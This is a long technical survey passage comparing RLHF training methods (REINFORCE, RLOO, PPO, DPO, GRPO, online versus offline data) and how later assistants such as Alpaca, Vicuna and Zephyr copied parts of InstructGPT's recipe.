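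REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) is a variant that finds a better baseline by sampling several responses to each prompt. Let $y_1,\dots,y_k$ be $k$ responses to the prompt $x$, and let $R_i$ be the reward model's score for $y_i$ minus its KL penalty. RLOO moves the policy in the direction

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\right]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

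The bracket compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. Suppose four responses earn 1.2, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1. The first response's baseline is the average of the other three, 0.27, so its advantage is 0.93. The remaining advantages are 0.13, −0.27 and −0.80. RLOO makes the first two responses more likely and the last two less likely, weighting each by the size of its advantage. RAFT would train on the first response and discard the rest. RLOO leaves a response's own reward out of its baseline because a baseline that depended on that response would bias the estimate.

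Ahmadian and colleagues tested these methods on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data, using Pythia-6.9B for both and also LLaMA 7B for dialogue. GPT-4 compared the outputs with the summaries or preferred answers in the datasets. REINFORCE beat PPO in all three settings, by 3.1, 8.7 and 23.3 points. RLOO with four samples beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points. RLOO also beat RAFT in every comparison with the same number of samples, although with four samples its lead in dialogue was less than 2 points.

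The team also examined why PPO's extra components helped so little. The setting $\lambda$ controls how far PPO's advantage relies on the value function's predictions. At $\lambda=0$, the advantage depends heavily on the next prediction, which reduces noise but passes on the value function's errors. At $\lambda=1$, it uses the reward the response actually earned, and the value function serves only as a baseline. The team tried $\lambda$ values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward improved with each increase.

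The noise that the value function is meant to reduce was apparently not much of a problem. Unlike a robot controller, which usually starts with random behaviour, a language model starts RL after pretraining and SFT. After the first token, the SFT model gave about 60% of the probability to its most likely next token and more than 90% to the top 16. With so few plausible choices, sampled responses give a fairly steady training signal.

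PPO's clip had even less effect. It changed the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and removing both the clip and the probability ratio slightly improved the reward. Schulman and colleagues' robot policies had collapsed without a clip or some other restraint, but those policies started from random weights and were trained with several passes over each batch. Fine-tuning changes a language model slowly enough that the clip is rarely needed.

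The successful PPO runs in the other studies don't contradict this. Ivison and colleagues made just one update on each batch of 64 responses before sampling again, so the clip could never take effect, just as it can't on InstructGPT's first minibatch. Their PPO was in effect a policy gradient with a learned value function. Dubois and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, which minimizes the value function's role. Online reinforcement learning against a reward model beat DPO and best-of-*n* in these studies, with little or no contribution from the features that distinguish PPO.

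### Why the rankings conflict

The table collects the main results. Scores in different rows are not comparable, because the judges and opponents differ.

| Test | Measure | SFT | DPO | PPO | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, LLaMA 7B | Human win rate against text-davinci-003 | 44.3% | not tested | 55.1% | Best-of-*n* 50.7%, expert iteration 45.7% |
| The same, in simulation | Simulated win rate against text-davinci-003 | 36.7% | 46.8% | 46.8% | Best-of-1,024 45.0%, expert iteration 41.9% |
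| Xu and colleagues, dialogue, Llama 2 7B | Separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.718 | Iterative DPO 0.678 |
| Xu and colleagues, CodeContest, Code Llama 34B | Problems solved | 15.2% | 0% | 22.4% | Iterative DPO 3.2% |
| Ivison and colleagues, TÜLU 2 13B | Average of 11 tests | 56.8 | 61.0 | 62.2 | PPO with larger reward model 62.8 |
| Ahmadian and colleagues, summaries, Pythia 6.9B | GPT-4 win rate against dataset summaries | not given | 66.6% | 67.6% | RLOO 77.9%, RAFT 73.2%, REINFORCE 70.7% |
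| Ahmadian and colleagues, dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | GPT-4 win rate against preferred answers | not given | 39.0% | 29.2% | RLOO 43.7%, RAFT 42.1%, REINFORCE 37.9% |
| Ahmadian and colleagues, dialogue, LLaMA 7B | GPT-4 win rate against preferred answers | not given | 61.9% | 32.0% | RLOO 64.1%, RAFT 63.3%, REINFORCE 55.3% |

The results conflict most on dialogue. Xu et al. and Ahmadian et al. both used Anthropic's data and 7-billion-parameter models from Meta, but PPO beat DPO in the first study and lost to it by 30 points in the second. Since the data and model size were so similar, the difference most likely comes from how each team ran PPO.

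#### PPO's settings

Xu and colleagues started with a basic version of PPO and added three improvements in turn. The first, advantage normalisation, rescales the advantages so that unusually large or small rewards do not destabilise training. The second uses larger batches, which average over more responses. The third slowly updates the reference model in the KL penalty towards the current policy, so that the penalty ties the policy less closely to the original SFT model.

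| Version | Dialogue score | Introductory APPS problems solved within 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% |

A team that stopped at the setup in the second row would have concluded that PPO makes a coding model much worse. On dialogue, though, even the basic version of PPO comfortably beat DPO, so these three details can't explain why PPO did so badly in Ahmadian and colleagues' dialogue tests.

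Other details can matter too. In *AlpacaFarm*, starting the value function from the reward model worked much better than starting from the SFT model, and normalising advantages over small minibatches made training unstable. Ivison and colleagues gave a large negative reward to any answer that reached the length limit before it was finished, a rule missing from the other implementations they compared. They also found that training for more than one pass over the prompts sometimes made the model collapse. Even with their final recipe, PPO lowered the average score of Llama 3 trained on the mixed prompts from the SFT model's 61.3 to 58.9.

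The advice on batch size seems contradictory. Ivison and colleagues tried sampling 512 responses at a time and updating on 64 of them, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Training was five times as fast but at first very unstable, because the value function's predictions were out of date by the later updates. Recomputing them before each update fixed the instability, but the score was 0.6 points lower than when sampling 64 at a time. Xu and colleagues found that larger batches helped a lot on code, possibly because few programs pass every test, so a small batch contains few successes to learn from.

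Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, and report little other tuning. On dialogue with LLaMA, their PPO model's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. A model that answers most requests in a sentence has probably learned a poor strategy. Their experiments are good evidence that REINFORCE and RLOO are easier to get working than PPO and that PPO's special features are unnecessary, but weaker evidence that RLOO would beat PPO by 32 points if specialists had tuned both.

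#### Length and style

Judges' preference for long answers makes the short PPO outputs look even worse, and it may have helped PPO elsewhere. In *AlpacaFarm*, crowd workers chose the longer answer 62% of the time and an answer containing a list 69% of the time. Preference training made answers longer, from an average of 278 characters for the SFT model to 565 for best-of-16 and 683 for PPO after 40 steps.

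Longer answers were not always more accurate. When asked who made Berlin, the SFT model output "the German people", while the PPO model output a paragraph of history that wrongly described Otto von Bismarck as the city's mayor. Dubois and colleagues say it is unclear whether their preference-trained models improved on knowledge or faithfulness.

An accidental experiment with ChatGPT hints at how much answer length can affect a model's win rate. When the team asked ChatGPT to keep answers below 1,000 characters, it won 61.4% of simulated comparisons with text-davinci-003. Without that request, and with a slightly different automatic judge, it won 89%. PPO's win rate was about the same under both judges, at 46.8% and 44%.

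Length cannot explain every result, however. The model trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples and the version of FeedME both wrote longer answers than the model trained on 10,000 examples, but people liked them less. RLOO beat DPO in Ahmadian and colleagues' dialogue tests even though its answers were much shorter. With LLaMA, RLOO led by only about 2 points on 1,000 prompts, which could easily be chance, but because the judge favours length, that lead probably understates RLOO's quality.

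Win rates also don't measure how varied a model's outputs are. Ahmadian and colleagues note, citing Kirk and colleagues, that RLHF often makes outputs less diverse. They measured diversity by how rarely pairs of words recur, and PPO scored highest at 0.60, compared with 0.50 for REINFORCE, 0.43 for RLOO and 0.39 for DPO. PPO's score is weak evidence of variety, though, because its answers were very short and left little room for repetition.

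#### Grading with the training signal

A comparison has a more serious fault when its judge resembles the source of the training signal. Ahmadian and colleagues' reward curves use the same reward model that their methods were trained against, as in the original RAFT tests. They also used its scores to choose which checkpoint to evaluate, which would favour a checkpoint whose actual quality had already started to fall if a method had begun to over-optimise. GPT-4's win rates mostly agree with the reward scores, which is reassuring, but Ahmadian and colleagues did not study over-optimisation or check the results with human judges.

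Using GPT-4 both to label the training data and to judge the results causes a similar problem. When Ivison and colleagues trained their best PPO model for three passes over UltraFeedback's prompts, its score on AlpacaEval 2, which GPT-4 judges, kept rising. But its score on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow precise instructions, peaked after half a pass, and its mathematics score peaked after one. Loosening the KL penalty also raised AlpacaEval 2 scores and lowered mathematics scores. Researchers who relied on GPT-4's judgments alone would have chosen a model that was worse at mathematics and at following precise instructions.

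The choice of judge can even reverse a ranking. Dubois and colleagues repeated their simulation with a single, consistent GPT-4 prompt supplying both the training labels and the verdicts. Over-optimisation disappeared, and best-of-1,024 did far better than PPO, whereas PPO had won with people in both roles. Most of the difference came from noise in the labels. When the team added random errors to GPT-4's choices, selecting from too many samples again made answers worse. Because human labels are noisy, selecting from a very large number of samples is likely to look better in a clean simulation than with real contractors.

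#### Where the preference data came from

DPO's results also varied with how closely the preference data matched the model's own outputs. In one safety experiment, Xu and colleagues started with a Llama 2 model trained on the Alpaca examples. After DPO on a separate set of safety comparisons, the model gave safe answers 55.4% of the time, compared with 99.5% after PPO. Fine-tuning the model on safe answers from that set before DPO raised the rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe raised it to 95.8%, but the resulting model was less helpful than the one trained with PPO.

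In *AlpacaFarm*, DPO matched PPO in simulation, and the starting model had written both answers in every pair. InstructGPT's rankings were more like those pairs than like the safety experiment's, because its contractors had mostly ranked answers from OpenAI's own SFT models. DPO would therefore have had a better chance with OpenAI's data than its worst results suggest.

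## Whether the model must learn from its own samples

DPO did best when the model being trained had written the responses in its preference data, so the source of the responses may matter as much as the algorithm. Comparisons of PPO and DPO usually change both at once. PPO learns from on-policy data, meaning responses the current policy has just written. DPO normally learns from offline data, a fixed set collected beforehand, but its loss accepts any pair of responses. Xu and colleagues tested an iterative DPO that used pairs the policy had written and a reward model had ranked. Online DPO does the same but collects new responses more often, in its strictest form at every training step.

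In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) asked whether each method draws fresh samples and whether it explicitly lowers the probability of bad responses, which they call a negative gradient.

| | Only raises good responses | Also pushes down bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | SFT, imitating preferred responses | DPO, IPO, SLiC-HF |
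| Fresh samples | RAFT, ReST | PPO, REINFORCE, RLOO, online DPO |

Several methods simpler than PPO also use both fresh samples and bad responses. If methods that use both do best, that supports the claim that online training is necessary, but not the claim that PPO is.

### What a fixed dataset leaves out

A dataset has good coverage if it contains the kinds of responses that a better policy would write. Suppose an SFT model answers a request for a condolence note with a long letter 95% of the time, a short, warm note 4.9% of the time and a curt single line 0.1% of the time. A set of 1,000 ranked pairs would contain about 98 short notes and two curt lines. If contractors prefer the short notes to the long letters, training will favour brevity, and the policy may soon write curt lines often. The chance that at least one pair compares a short note with a curt line is only about 9%, so the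 dataset probably has no such comparison to discourage this. A policy that trains on its own samples would produce curt lines as it learned to be brief, and the reward model could then give them low scores.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They define global coverage as the condition that, for every possible policy $\pi$,

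$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy. Global coverage means that no possible policy gives any response more than $C$ times the probability that the reference model gives it. One possible policy always writes the same response, so the reference model must give every response a probability of at least $1/C$. Useful language models don't do this for any reasonable $C$, because they give almost no probability to most strings of words. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs the bound to hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

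Song and colleagues' counterexample resembles the toy case in which DPO could move 98% of the probability to a response that nobody had rated. That was possible because DPO's loss depended only on the margin between two responses, but the counterexample shows that DPO can fail even when its implicit rewards are almost exactly right. Suppose the reference model writes only A and B, each half the time, and the correct reward for both is 0. With $\beta=0.1$, a DPO policy whose implicit rewards are both −0.01 gives each response a probability of $0.5\,e^{-0.1}$, or 45.2%. The remaining 9.5% can go to a third response that the reference model never writes, for which PPO's KL penalty would be infinite.

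The penalty protects PPO only if the reward model's scores are bounded. If every score lies between $-R$ and $R$, the best penalised policy can gain at most $2R$ in score over the reference model, so its penalty is at most $2R$ and its KL divergence from that model is at most $2R/\beta$. With $R=1$ and InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the limit is 100 nats, which is so loose that a policy within it could still make some rare responses enormously more likely. The theorem explains how DPO can go wrong where PPO need not, but it doesn't predict how large the difference will be.

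Song and colleagues also tested a remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which trains on fixed pairs with the DPO loss but measures a KL penalty on fresh responses. These responses aren't scored, so HyPO needs no reward model. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% as judged by GPT-4, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and the KL divergence fell from 69 nats to 49. On AlpacaEval 2, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the improvement was smaller, from 28.4% to 30.7%. Fresh samples can therefore help even when they are used only to measure the policy's drift. But Song and colleagues note that HyPO's summaries still had a lower win rate than PPO's in an earlier paper, so scoring the fresh samples probably helps further.

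### What bad responses add

A model that only imitates preferred responses cannot move far from the model that wrote them. Suppose an SFT model writes a better kind of answer 1% of the time, and people prefer it to an ordinary answer in 62% of comparisons. If the SFT model writes both answers in every pair, the better kind makes up 1.2% of the preferred answers, so a policy that imitates those answers perfectly also writes it 1.2% of the time. The objective that PPO and DPO share allows a much larger change. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 62% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy for the shared objective multiplies the odds of the better answer by $e^5$, or about 148, so it writes that answer 60% of the time.

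Imitation could reach the 60%, but it would take more than 20 rounds, each with new samples and new rankings. DPO can train toward the 60% directly because it contrasts good answers with bad ones. Imitation is also faster when it uses only the best of many samples, as RAFT does.

Whether the model must learn from its own samples depends on how often the SFT model already writes good responses. Tajwar and colleagues tested this with tasks in which they controlled which responses counted as best. In one, shorter responses were always better, so the best responses were ones the SFT model rarely wrote. In another, the best response was the one closest to the dataset's average length, which the SFT model wrote very often. On the first task, PPO did better when it sampled new responses more often, and DPO did much better than imitating the preferred responses. On the second, neither sampling more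 often nor using DPO made much difference. Online DPO, which combines DPO with sampling new responses, did best when good responses were rare, beating PPO.

The results with more realistic data are similar but less complete. With a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm's prompts, training on older samples lowered the scores of both REINFORCE and a method that imitates samples in proportion to their reward. DPO also improved more than imitation on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. A reward model scored all of these runs. The evidence that fresh samples and a negative gradient work best together comes only from the artificial tasks.

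InstructGPT probably resembled the first task more than the second. Tajwar and colleagues point out that raters prefer long answers, which tends to put the highest-scoring responses outside what the SFT model normally writes. If so, fresh samples would have helped OpenAI, although they may have helped partly by teaching the model to write longer answers.

One of Tajwar and colleagues' experiments also gives some support to PPO's clip. On the short-response task, PPO did about as well with eight training steps on each batch as with one, while an imitation method improved with a second step but got worse with many more. They attribute PPO's result to its limit on updates from old samples. Reusing batches this way means PPO needs fewer samples, but the experiment does not show that PPO can reach a better policy than an algorithm that samples again after each step.

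### The same loss with and without fresh samples

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind isolated the effect of the data by keeping the loss the same. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, they trained policies with the IPO loss, either on a fixed preference dataset or on fresh pairs ranked by a preference model. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger model replaced human judges. This "golden" model, with 11 billion parameters, labelled the fixed dataset, and the preference model learned from the same labels. The policies and the preference model had 770 million parameters each.

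Online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four datasets (two of dialogue from Anthropic, one of summaries and one from Chatbot Arena). It also generally did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, so poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the gap. They then tested five other explanations.

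The most revealing test, which was of coverage, involved training a new policy offline on every pair that an online run had generated. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. When the order was random, the policy trained on the same responses and labels, but on most of the datasets it did little better than one trained on the original offline data. The order apparently matters because a pair is most useful when the policy is likely to write responses like the two in it. If a pair from late in the online run is shown early, it compares two responses that the policy would almost never produce at that stage.

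Better responses in the training data didn't help either. Offline training barely improved on the SFT model even when both responses in every pair came from a finished online policy, which wrote far better responses than the SFT model did. The offline policies ranked about 60% to 70% of the pairs in the fixed dataset correctly, while the online policies ranked fewer than half correctly and still wrote better responses, so poor ranking doesn't explain why the offline policies did worse. The gap narrowed only slowly with larger policies, of up to 11 billion parameters. InstructGPT's largest policy was about 16 times that size, so these results don't rule out a small gap at that scale.

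The fifth explanation was that the gap came from using losses that contrast two responses. Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain imitation of the better response in each pair. Online training still did better than offline training on most of the datasets, but training on the shuffled online data now did about as well as online training. For imitation, then, coverage seems to explain most of the gap. Chatbot Arena was an exception throughout, since shuffled data nearly matched online training there even with IPO, and offline data did as well as fresh samples with imitation.

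The shuffling experiment can be reconciled with Song and colleagues, although it seems to contradict them. The shuffled dataset covers responses that the online policy generated on its way to a good result. An offline policy takes a different path and can still drift to responses that appear nowhere in the data, which is the failure the theorem describes.

Offline training did improve when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model, because the policy's first steps were then close to those of online training. OpenAI's rankings mostly met this condition. Tang and colleagues also found that a small amount of shuffling did no harm. They do not conclude that offline methods must perform worse, since a developer who keeps refreshing a fixed dataset is in effect training online.

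### How a reward model can improve on its own data

These results are puzzling because the fresh samples contain no new human judgements. The reward model that scores them learned from the same rankings that DPO uses directly. By the data processing inequality from information theory, a reward model can lose information about people's preferences but cannot add any. One would therefore expect the extra stage to waste computing at best.

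Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that under ideal conditions the model doesn't need to learn from its own samples. If the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, and every stage of training finds its optimum, then RLHF and DPO give the same policy, however few the rankings are. Song and colleagues reached a different result because they assumed bounded scores for the reward model but not for DPO's implicit reward.

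The team then ran an experiment as close to those ideal conditions as it could. It trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO with identical settings for the offline and online runs. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy, with one additional layer, and was trained on the same pairs. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new pair. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the online model's summaries clearly beat the offline model's. Online training even improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human data.

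Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap. A difference in regularisation could not be the whole reason, because both runs had the same penalty for moving away from the reference model. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly changed the win rate, which counts against the idea that additional samples simply made the optimisation easier. The gain also persisted when every response in the data came from the SFT model, which counts against the suspicion that reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. They did find that a separate reward model judged unseen pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit one and picked better summaries in best-of-*n* selection, but this did not explain why two nearly identical networks trained on the same pairs should differ.

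They answer that judging is often simpler than writing. Checking a route through a maze, for example, only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough to represent either. So a reward model can learn to judge responses well from a set of rankings too small to train a policy to write them well.

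Suppose 1,000 policies fit the rankings about equally well, but only ten of them would result from optimising a simple rule, such as "cover the main points and be brief". Offline DPO may produce any of the 1,000, while training a reward model first and then optimising against it produces one of the ten. If people's preferences follow a fairly simple rule, those ten are much more likely to match them. The reward model helps by excluding policies that no simple rule would produce, though it adds no information about what people prefer.

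In support, the team found that a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one of the same size, and that a much larger one did no better. A simple reward model was apparently enough for this task. But Ivison and colleagues' larger reward model greatly improved best-of-16 selection on tasks that included mathematics, where judging an answer is harder. So the argument may apply less well to some requests an assistant receives.

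Swamy and colleagues describe their hypothesis as the one with the least evidence against it, which fairly reflects how far the experiments go. If the hypothesis is right, it is a reason to keep InstructGPT's reward model and fresh samples, but not PPO, since every run in these experiments used the DPO loss.

### How fresh the samples need to be

Much of the later work on this question uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper version of PPO for mathematics. GRPO has no value function. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

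$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the denominator is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The correct ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets 2.65 and the others −0.38, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the group teaches the policy nothing. Lambert's book on RLHF notes that developers often use far more samples per prompt with GRPO than with PPO, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the rest of its group.

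GRPO keeps PPO's clip but otherwise differs little from RLOO. RLOO's advantage is $n/(n-1)$ times the difference between a reward and the group's average reward. GRPO's advantage differs only in omitting the $n/(n-1)$ factor and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used GRPO and DPO to test how often a policy needs new samples. The Meta team started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often they updated the model that generated the training responses. Offline DPO used only responses from the starting model, online DPO updated the generator at every step, and "semi-online" DPO updated it every 5, 10 or 100 steps. For ordinary requests, an existing reward model scored the training responses, and GPT-4 judged the trained models' responses on AlpacaEval 2, with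 a correction for length. For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the known one.

| Training | Ordinary requests: win rate | Mathematics (Math500): accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27% | 47% |
| Offline DPO | 53% | 54% |
| DPO, new generator every 100 steps | not tested | 59% |
| DPO, new generator every 10 steps | 82% | 57% |
| DPO, new generator every 5 steps | 79% | not tested |
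| Online DPO | 83% | 58–59% |
| GRPO | 75% | 58–59% |

Offline DPO achieved about half of the improvement on both tasks. Nearly all the rest came from refreshing the samples occasionally, and in mathematics every 100 steps was enough. The online and semi-online runs in mathematics differed only within the margin of error. On ordinary requests, GRPO did somewhat worse than online DPO.

This comparison is cleaner than most because the offline and online DPO runs used the same reward model and starting model. It still differs from InstructGPT because Meta had already given the starting model extensive assistant training. A model fresh from SFT might gain more or less from online samples.

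InstructGPT's PPO stage was semi-online by this definition, because it took eight training steps on each batch of responses. Llama 2's rounds of rejection sampling were much further apart. The results suggest that a developer has a lot of freedom between those extremes. This matters for cost, because many machines can generate responses in parallel if they don't need the newest version of the policy.

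Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO with one update per batch, so the clip never took effect, and they did not divide the advantage by the standard deviation. Their GRPO was therefore RLOO with a different step size, apart from how it applied the KL penalty. Its success is further evidence that online training works without the features specific to PPO.

### Rewards that a program can check

In mathematics and coding, bad samples may matter less than the artificial tasks suggest. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared RAFT, which here trains only on correct answers, with GRPO and PPO on reasoning tasks. RAFT was competitive with both. In their tests, GRPO's main advantage came from ignoring prompts to which every answer was wrong, rather than from normalising rewards. On such a prompt, a method that penalises wrong answers pushes the policy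 away from every sampled answer without indicating a better one. The paper's own policy-gradient variant drops both these prompts and those to which every answer was correct.

The original RAFT paper's two lead authors were on the team, so the team had a stake in RAFT, but its result fits Tajwar and colleagues' findings. If a model already solves a problem in some of its attempts, imitating those attempts can be enough. RAFT in this form still draws fresh samples, so its success is evidence against needing PPO or a negative gradient, but not against needing online data.

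Using a program to check answers also removes the puzzle that Swamy and colleagues set out to solve. A reward model's score for a new answer is a guess based on old rankings. But when a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs it against tests, the result is a fact about that answer that no earlier dataset contained, so it is unsurprising that fresh samples help. The policy also has much less opportunity to exploit errors in the reward, so a developer can train for longer before over-optimisation sets in.

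Training against an exact check can work poorly if the check gives too little credit for partial success. When Bagirov and colleagues rewarded their coding model only for programs that passed every test, GRPO lowered its success rate on a single attempt from 21.1% to 9.2%. A reward model gives every response a graded score, an advantage its critics tend to overlook.

Online reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can improve a language model without a reward model or human preference data. That success is little evidence about whether InstructGPT needed online training, because the conditions that make it work so well in mathematics, where a program can check a solution, were missing in 2022. OpenAI had no program that could determine whether a customer would like a story or a summary, so the PPO stage scored every new response with a reward model that predicted what contractors would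 prefer.

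## Which parts of the recipe other developers copied

A team copying InstructGPT in 2022 needed a capable pretrained model, prompts from real users, demonstrations, preference labels, a reward model, and the computing power and expertise to run PPO. By the end of 2023, developers had released popular assistants built without one or more of these. Their reports are weaker evidence than the side-by-side tests because each developer changed several things at once, but they cover larger models and assistants that many people used.

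Anthropic stayed close to OpenAI's method. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an assistant that Anthropic trained with PPO against a "preference model", its name for a reward model. The reward was the preference model's score minus a KL penalty, as in InstructGPT. Anthropic relied less on human-written prompts than OpenAI, whose PPO prompts all came from customers. It used 137,000 prompts from its own dataset and 369,000, or 73% of the total, that a language model wrote after being shown about ten good human queries.

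### Training on OpenAI's outputs

The first cheap copies stopped after supervised fine-tuning. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, March 2023) described a 7-billion-parameter assistant built at Stanford. The team started with 175 human-written instructions and answers, had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 more for less than $500, and fine-tuned LLaMA on the result. Training took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison by the five student authors, Alpaca's answers won 90 times and text-davinci-003's won 89 times.

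That near tie did not recur in *AlpacaFarm*'s larger test, where a model trained on the same examples won only 40.7% of comparisons. Taori and colleagues also limited Alpaca to academic research, because OpenAI's terms of use prohibited customers from developing competing models with its outputs and Meta had licensed LLaMA for non-commercial use.

LMSYS, a group of university researchers, released *Vicuna* (2023) later that month. Vicuna was trained on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT, so it had prompts from real users, which Alpaca lacked. Training the 13-billion-parameter version took a day on eight GPUs and cost about $300. LMSYS puts the pretraining of the same-sized LLaMA at 135,000 GPU-hours, about 700 times as much as Vicuna's fine-tuning, so Meta had paid for nearly all the computing behind Vicuna.

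GPT-4 scored answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. Even untuned LLaMA earned 74% of Vicuna's total on the same scale, so the 92% figure understates the gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer at least as good as ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not good at judging coding and mathematics.

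### What imitation transferred

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley (2023) tested how much of ChatGPT's ability imitation models had acquired. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, the largest share of it from ShareGPT. Crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal or better. The prompts included no coding, which the workers could not have reviewed reliably.

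The results were very different on tests with known answers. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before this training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. Scores on tests of coding and general knowledge did not improve either, however much imitation data the team added, but moving to a larger pretrained model raised them substantially. Part of the drop on Natural Questions may be due to format, because the test requires an exact match and the training data taught the model to answer conversationally. When the team instead trained the model on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test, the score rose to 27, which suggests that ChatGPT's performance on one narrow task was much easier to copy than its general ability.

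ChatGPT's style was easy to copy too. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, untuned LLaMA also wrote a list 13% of the time. The model trained on the most imitation data did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. With imitation training, the share of answers with an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4, rose from 57% to 98%.

One published example shows how imitating ChatGPT's style could mislead a rater. A user asked how actor-critic methods, which add a learned value function (the critic) to the policy gradient, improve on REINFORCE. The imitation model wrote an overview and a tidy list much like ChatGPT's, but it falsely claimed that standard REINFORCE, which has no critic, uses a separate one for each action.

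Gudibande and colleagues cite Schulman and Goldberg, who had both predicted that imitation would produce confident errors. The experiment does not test Schulman and Goldberg's explanation, because the team did not separate facts LLaMA had learned from facts it had not. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model matters most, and that a developer with one as good as a rival's could copy the rival's manner without paying for annotation. They also suggest that a developer could get more from the stronger model by using it in RLHF.

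### Preferences labelled by a stronger model

A Hugging Face team soon did something similar with DPO. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) followed InstructGPT's stages but used language models in place of people at each one. The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open pretrained model, on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts. For each prompt, they treated the response GPT-4 had rated best as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. A typical run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

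Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, which was trained with far more human feedback and a final PPO stage. It also beat Xwin-LM 7B, which scored 6.19 and was trained using PPO with feedback from a stronger model. Neither result isolates the effect of DPO, because Zephyr had a different pretrained model from Llama 2-Chat, and GPT-4 both labelled Zephyr's training data and scored the test. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is biased towards models distilled from it.

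The comparison of training stages is more informative because every version started from Mistral 7B. The last column gives the results of GPT-4's comparison of each model with text-davinci-003.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then imitation of the top-rated responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

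The paper describes the gain from DPO as large on both tests, but on AlpacaEval it is 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.2 on each figure. The final model did reach 90.6% after three passes of DPO. The first row shows that DPO could not replace the demonstrations. In a published example, the model trained without SFT answered a riddle correctly but then kept printing the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's, so it had not learned the form of a conversation.

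Ivison, Wang and colleagues, who later compared DPO with PPO, showed in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) that the same settings worked on much larger models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 326,154 examples, many of them written by OpenAI's models, and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. The 70-billion-parameter run took about a week on a 512-core TPU system. DPO raised that model's AlpacaEval win rate from 86.6% to 95.1%, but lowered its average over seven tests from 73.8 to 72.1. The average fell because the score on a multilingual test dropped from 53.6 to 35.8; the average of the other six tests rose.

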